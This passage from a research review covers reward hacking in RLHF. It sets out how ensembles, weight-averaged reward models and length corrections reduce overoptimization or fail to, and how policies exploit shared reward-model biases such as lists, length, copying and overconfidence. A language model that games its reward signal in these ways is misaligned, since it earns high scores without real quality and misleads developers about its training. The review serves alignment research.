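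Flipping labels also reduced accuracy much more than answer quality. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy from 68.2% to 51.9%, barely better than guessing, but its win rate against the starting model fell only from 67.0% to 64.4%. At that flip rate, FA-DPO's win rate was 2.55 points higher than ordinary DPO's, a much smaller lead than the accuracy figures would suggest. With 1,000 test prompts, sampling error alone could account for much of that lead.

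### Uniform flips are still common

Xu and colleagues say earlier work on noisy preferences focused on random label flips at a fixed rate, and newer work still uses them. For example, BNRM, the Bayesian reward model, showed a best improvement of 16.7% with 40% of labels flipped. Even if that is a relative figure, it amounts to at least 8 points of accuracy, assuming the ordinary model did no worse than guessing. That is at least twice BNRM's largest gain on Gemma 2 2B with 40,000 unflipped pairs. But few annotators are likely to be wrong 40% of the time, and those who are may not make their mistakes at random.

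Image classification is a partial parallel, because researchers can compare ordinary people's labels with accepted correct ones. Ranjan and colleagues' ensembles helped more with individual people's labels than with clean ones, so real human mistakes can increase an ensemble's gain. Testing whether random mistakes would exaggerate that gain would require comparing those runs with runs in which the same share of labels were wrong at random.

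The numbers would not carry over directly to preferences. A random wrong image label can be any of several classes, so the influence of wrong labels is split among many alternatives, while a wrong preference label always supports the other response in the pair.

### How to compare kinds of noise fairly

The closest existing comparison for reward hacking mitigations comes from Ramé and colleagues' weight averaging experiments. The gain from weight averaging grew when they replaced labels that matched the grader with another language model's labels, and grew again when they added random flips. Disagreements between two language models probably follow some pattern, so patterned errors may increase the gain too. Random flips increased the gain somewhat more per point of disagreement, but each condition had only one set of reward models, so the difference could easily be chance.

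A proper test would use one gold model and one set of pairs to produce several sets of labels with the same overall error rate. One set would have uniform flips. Another would have Bradley-Terry noise, with the temperature chosen to match that error rate. A third would have errors that favor longer responses.

The experiment should match error rates at both 15% and 25%, because the third set's errors can have different effects at the two rates. Suppose the shorter response is better in 40% of pairs, and annotators err only on those. For 15% of all labels to be wrong, they must choose the longer, worse response in 37.5% of those pairs. For 25% to be wrong, they must do so in 62.5%. Most labels on these pairs are therefore still correct at the lower rate, but most are wrong at the higher rate, and every member of an ensemble can then learn the same mistake.

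The experimenter would then train a single reward model, an ensemble, a weight-averaged model and a regularized model on each set of labels, and repeat every run with new seeds. The comparison needs gold scores after optimization as well as accuracy on held-out pairs, because the FA-DPO results show that accuracy alone would not be enough. The experimenter would measure gold scores both at a fixed amount of optimization and at each method's best.

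Different kinds of noise may harm the single reward model by different amounts even at the same error rate, which would change how much room the ensemble has to improve on it. The experimenter could add a second comparison, adjusting the error rates until the single model reaches the same gold score under every kind of noise. If the ensemble then gained much more under uniform flips than under errors that favor longer responses, experiments with uniform flips would overstate its value to developers whose annotators have that bias.

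## What remains of the gains when people supply the labels?

Much of the gain from ensembles remains when people supply the labels. In the main test on human preferences, ensembles beat single reward models on both preference tasks and at all three model sizes. More than half of their advantage under reinforcement learning remained after tuning the KL penalty, except with the smallest reward models. But the ensembles did not stop language models from exploiting errors that the ensemble members shared. The evidence for weight averaging on human labels is mostly that Google DeepMind has used it in a released model, which reveals little about how much it helps.

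### Twenty-five reward models for each task

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) used models that are small by current standards and two sets of human preferences, TL;DR and Helpfulness. TL;DR contains the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Helpfulness has 44,000 examples in which people chose the more helpful of two replies from an assistant. The team trained reward models on half of these examples and kept the other half for the language model.

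They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text, differed between runs of the same size. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model on the preferences five times, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. From these they could build two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble, the kind Coste and colleagues used, all start from the same pretrained model, while each member of a pretraining ensemble starts from a different one.

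Two models graded the results: a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human preferences, and PaLM 2, a language model not trained on them. The team asked PaLM 2 which of two responses was better, eight times in each order, and took the majority answer. People supplied the training labels but did not judge the final responses. If the labels contain a systematic error, the larger T5 model may well have learned it too.

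The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, so one ensemble member could score every response to a prompt five points lower than the others do. The worst-case rule, which takes the lowest score, would then use only that member's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps the scores centered near zero.

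### What reward models from one pretraining run share

For each size and task, the 25 reward models' accuracies on held-out pairs had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The models differed much more when the team used them to select responses. The table shows how reward models scored the TL;DR summaries that one of them had picked as the best of 64.

| Reward model size | Model that picked the summary | Others from the same pretraining run | Models from other pretraining runs |
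|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At the largest size, the model that made the selection scored its picks 0.53 points higher than models from other pretraining runs did. It scored them only 0.25 points higher than models from the same run did, about half as large a gap. At the two smaller sizes, the same-run gap was less than a third of the gap with other runs. The true overestimate may be larger than either comparison shows, because all 25 models learned from the same human labels and could share errors.

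Averaging does not reduce mistakes that come from the pretraining run in a fine-tuning ensemble, because all the members share them, but it does in a pretraining ensemble, where each member has its own pretraining run. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, an earlier study by Gleave and Irving reported negative results with reward model ensembles and suggested that shared pretraining was the cause.

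The reward models also made different choices. Two 3-billion-parameter reward models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary out of 64 for 43% of posts, compared with 26% for two from different runs. If they had guessed, they would have agreed less than 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the language model's outputs, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

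Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, so much of the later work has ensemble members share more of their parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison of two such designs, in which giving each member its own low-rank adapters worked better against reward hacking than giving each member only its own scoring layer. This fits the pattern, since adapters let members differ more, but neither design varies the pretraining.

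Combining reward models built on different companies' language models might be an affordable alternative, since their errors differ in at least one respect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models based on Llama favored words about agency, such as individual achievement, while those based on Gemma favored words about communion, such as relationships with others. The language models showed the same difference before reward training. A prediction ensemble could average over this difference, but weight averaging could not because it requires the reward models to share a pretrained model.

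### Gains in best-of-n sampling

The next table gives the percentage of prompts on which the selected response beat one from the unoptimized language model, as judged by the larger T5 model. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for Helpfulness.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
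| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Both kinds of ensemble won more often than the average single model in every row. With the largest models on TL;DR, a single reward model's picks lost 14.7% of comparisons. The fine-tuning ensemble removed about a seventh of those losses, and the pretraining ensemble removed about a third. Neither gain shrank steadily as the reward models grew, so these results don't suggest that ensembles are useful only for very small models.

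The team had the resources to run PaLM 2 only for the largest reward models. Its ratings were also significantly lower for single models than for ensembles on both tasks. On TL;DR, the ratings confirmed the extra benefit of pretraining ensembles, but on Helpfulness they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

Averaging the ensemble members' scores usually matched or beat the more cautious rules. For the 3-billion-parameter pretraining ensemble on TL;DR, averaging won 90.0% of comparisons, while using the lowest score won 88.3%. In the human-label runs, the cautious rules did slightly better only on TL;DR with smaller reward models. Coste and colleagues had found that cautious rules did better, but they sampled up to 12,500 responses. With at most 64, a rare response that one member greatly overrates is much less likely to appear.

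### Reinforcement learning with a tuned penalty

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained language models with PPO at several strengths of the KL penalty, for 20,000 steps each. They published every final score, so readers can check how much of an ensemble's gain comes from comparing it with a baseline that is past its peak.

The table shows the gain of each mean ensemble over single reward models, in points of the larger T5 model's score. The middle columns compare all methods at the weakest penalty tested for each row. The last two columns compare them with each method, including the single model, at its own best penalty.

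| Task and reward model size | Fine-tuning, weakest penalty | Pretraining, weakest penalty | Fine-tuning, best penalty | Pretraining, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 0.39 | 1.57 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
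| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

With the smallest reward models, most of the gain came from a baseline that had collapsed. On TL;DR, a gain of 0.97 points fell to 0.05 when each method used a suitable penalty. An experimenter who tested only small reward models with a weak penalty could therefore report a large, misleading gain without flipping any labels.

With the larger, 3-billion-parameter reward models, however, both ensembles beat the single model by more than 0.6 points on TL;DR, even though the single model scored best at the weakest penalty tested and so had not passed its peak. The fine-tuning ensemble did practically as well as the pretraining ensemble. This is the clearest evidence that fine-tuning ensembles, which take less compute to train, can help when people supply the labels and the baseline is tuned.

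These figures may miss each method's true optimum because the penalties tested were widely spaced. A more serious problem is that the larger T5 model was trained on the same labels as the reward models it was used to grade. Evaluating the same policies with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as the language model moved further from its starting point. Even so, pretraining ensembles matched or beat the alternatives' win rates at a smaller KL distance.

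### Human labels against synthetic ones

Overoptimization also persisted according to the T5 judge's scores. It was most common with single reward models, frequent with fine-tuning ensembles and rare with pretraining ensembles, where it occurred only at the smallest size. Eisenstein and colleagues wrote that their "experiments on real data yield more negative conclusions" than those of Coste and colleagues about whether ensembles can eliminate overoptimization.

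The two studies also differed in their models, data and judges, so the difference may have little to do with who supplied the labels. Coste and colleagues used Pythia models and AlpacaFarm instructions, with 46,000 labeled pairs, and judged the results with a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues used T5 reward models, trained the Helpfulness ones on about 22,000 pairs, and used the larger T5 model and PaLM 2 as judges.

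Training length is another likely cause. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during PPO runs that mostly lasted 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues objected that a policy partway through training may not be the best available at its KL distance, and they trained theirs roughly to convergence. More training gives the language model more chances to find errors that the ensemble's members share. Coste and colleagues, who used synthetic labels, also saw some decline under PPO without a KL penalty, so the two sets of results conflict less than the quotation suggests.

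The sizes of the gains can't be compared directly either, because Coste and colleagues' win rates compare an ensemble with single reward models, while Eisenstein and colleagues' compare each method with the unoptimized language model. The human-label study also injected no extra label flips, so it cannot show whether noise enlarges an ensemble's benefit.

A direct test would change only the labels. An experimenter could use the larger T5 model to relabel the TL;DR pairs, then train the same grid of reward models on both sets of labels. Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 pretrained models, so the experimenter could skip pretraining, the most expensive step. People would have to judge the final summaries, because the larger T5 model would otherwise be grading reward models trained on its own labels.

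### Averaged reward models in a released system

Google DeepMind used weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback data to train Gemma 3, a family of language models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters and publicly downloadable weights. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from these reward models, using an improved version of WARM.

This shows that weight averaging is more than a laboratory technique, but it doesn't measure the gain. Voters in blind comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, rated the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 well above its predecessor, 1338 to 1220 on a chess-style scale. But the developers also changed the architecture, the training data and other parts of the post-training between the two versions. The Gemma 3 report's ablations, which test one change at a time, cover the architecture and vision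 but not the reward models.

Google DeepMind also combined averaged reward models with feedback from running the model's code and with known answers to math problems. Neither of these other sources of reward depends on learned preferences, so neither has the errors that averaging is meant to reduce. The more training relies on such checks, the less a better preference reward model can improve the overall result.

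*Gemma* (2024) describes a different safeguard for the first Gemma models. The developers trained a reward model on human preference pairs, then used a large language model as a separate judge to choose training settings and limit reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 in a similar way, and it detected declines that a judge trained on the same preferences had missed. Developers can use both safeguards by having a separate judge check a language model trained against an averaged reward model.

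It is less clear whether newer versions still use averaged reward models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before answering. That approach may well include averaged reward models, but the description of instruction tuning does not mention them.

### Errors that an ensemble keeps

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in the language models' outputs that ensembles did not prevent. They trained policies against a pretraining ensemble and against its individual members, then compared the policies' outputs with the responses in the preference data.

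On Helpfulness, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to about 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble. On TL;DR, the ensemble's summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. A third task rewarded summaries for factual consistency with a news article. Under every member, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Both kinds of ensemble improved results only slightly on that task.

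Human preferences explain part of this. People slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, and optimization greatly amplified both. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the reward models apparently learned to favor them without any clear preference in the labels. Correcting annotators' mistakes would not necessarily remove this kind of error. Reward models from different pretraining runs can still share it, since all five runs used the same architecture and the same collection of web text.

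A small error is enough to produce such a large change. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model. If the reward model gives lists an extra δ points, and they are otherwise as good as other answers, optimization multiplies the odds of a list by exp(δ/β). Going from 8% to 50% raises the odds about 11.5 times. At β = 0.05, the value in the Helpfulness run, this takes a δ of only 0.05 × log 11.5, or about 0.12 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model with that bias would expect a list to win 53% of the time against an equally good answer without one. Such a slight bias would be very hard to notice in accuracy on held-out pairs.

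Averaging does not reduce a bias δ that every ensemble member shares. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* attributes Eisenstein and colleagues' results to this. It also proves that the expected gap between the policy's quality and the limit set by the shared bias shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of members.

Disagreement among the ensemble members does not reveal the problem either. Members tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but they can all be confidently wrong about responses unlike any in their training data, and optimization moves the language model towards such responses.

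It is unclear how harmful these changes were. A list can be a good answer, and AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers usually preferred responses with one. Eisenstein and colleagues inferred exploitation mainly from how far the outputs had moved from the preference data, and nobody asked people whether the longer summaries or more frequent lists were worse. PaLM 2's falling win rates suggest that some of the changes lowered quality.

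### Correcting one shared error at a time

If an ensemble cannot remove a known bias, a developer might correct the bias directly, for example by subtracting points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that this can move the problem elsewhere. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, with the reward

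r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100,

where a token is a word or part of a word. They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs each. The table shows the averages without the penalty and with the strongest one.

| Measure | No length penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.50 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
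| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the training a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the starting model's levels, which suggests the penalty was the cause. A plausible explanation is that expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The team found no significant change in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

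Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can rule out this outcome. In their example, the reward model adds up length, confidence and true quality with equal weight, and the correction removes length. All three features have a variance of 1. After optimization with a KL penalty of strength β, the correction changes the result by

change in quality = −ρ(length, quality)/β

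change in confidence = −ρ(length, confidence)/β,

where each ρ is a correlation among the starting model's responses. If its longer answers are usually worse, the correction improves quality. If they are usually better, the same correction does harm. A benchmark of fixed responses gives the same result in both cases, because it contains no information about which starting model the developer will use.

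The proof concerns corrections of a single named bias, so it doesn't apply directly to ensembles or general regularizers such as GRM. But it is a reason to be cautious about accuracy gains on fixed pairs. For example, GRM's higher accuracy on MT-Bench does not show what a language model will do when optimized against GRM.

The team then tested two published length corrections with best-of-n sampling on five reward models. One correction had reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses to AlpacaEval, a set of instructions. But best-of-n sampling chooses among responses to the same prompt, and within prompts, the four most recent reward models favored shorter responses after the correction. For three of them, this correlation was stronger than the original one. On a set of math problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one reward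 model.

None of the 30 published works on mitigating such biases reported enough to establish that it had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. Twelve showed that answers improved after optimization, but did not track a full set of other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two different starting models against the corrected reward model, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy.

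Their analysis is also relevant to replacing people with a gold model. A correction depends on the labeled responses used to fit it, so corrections fitted to human preferences and to a language model's preferences can have different side effects, even if each removes the measured length bias on its own data. In a simulation, the team changed only the average value of the targeted feature in the responses used to fit the correction. True quality rose by 0.14 points with one average and fell by 0.10 with the other.
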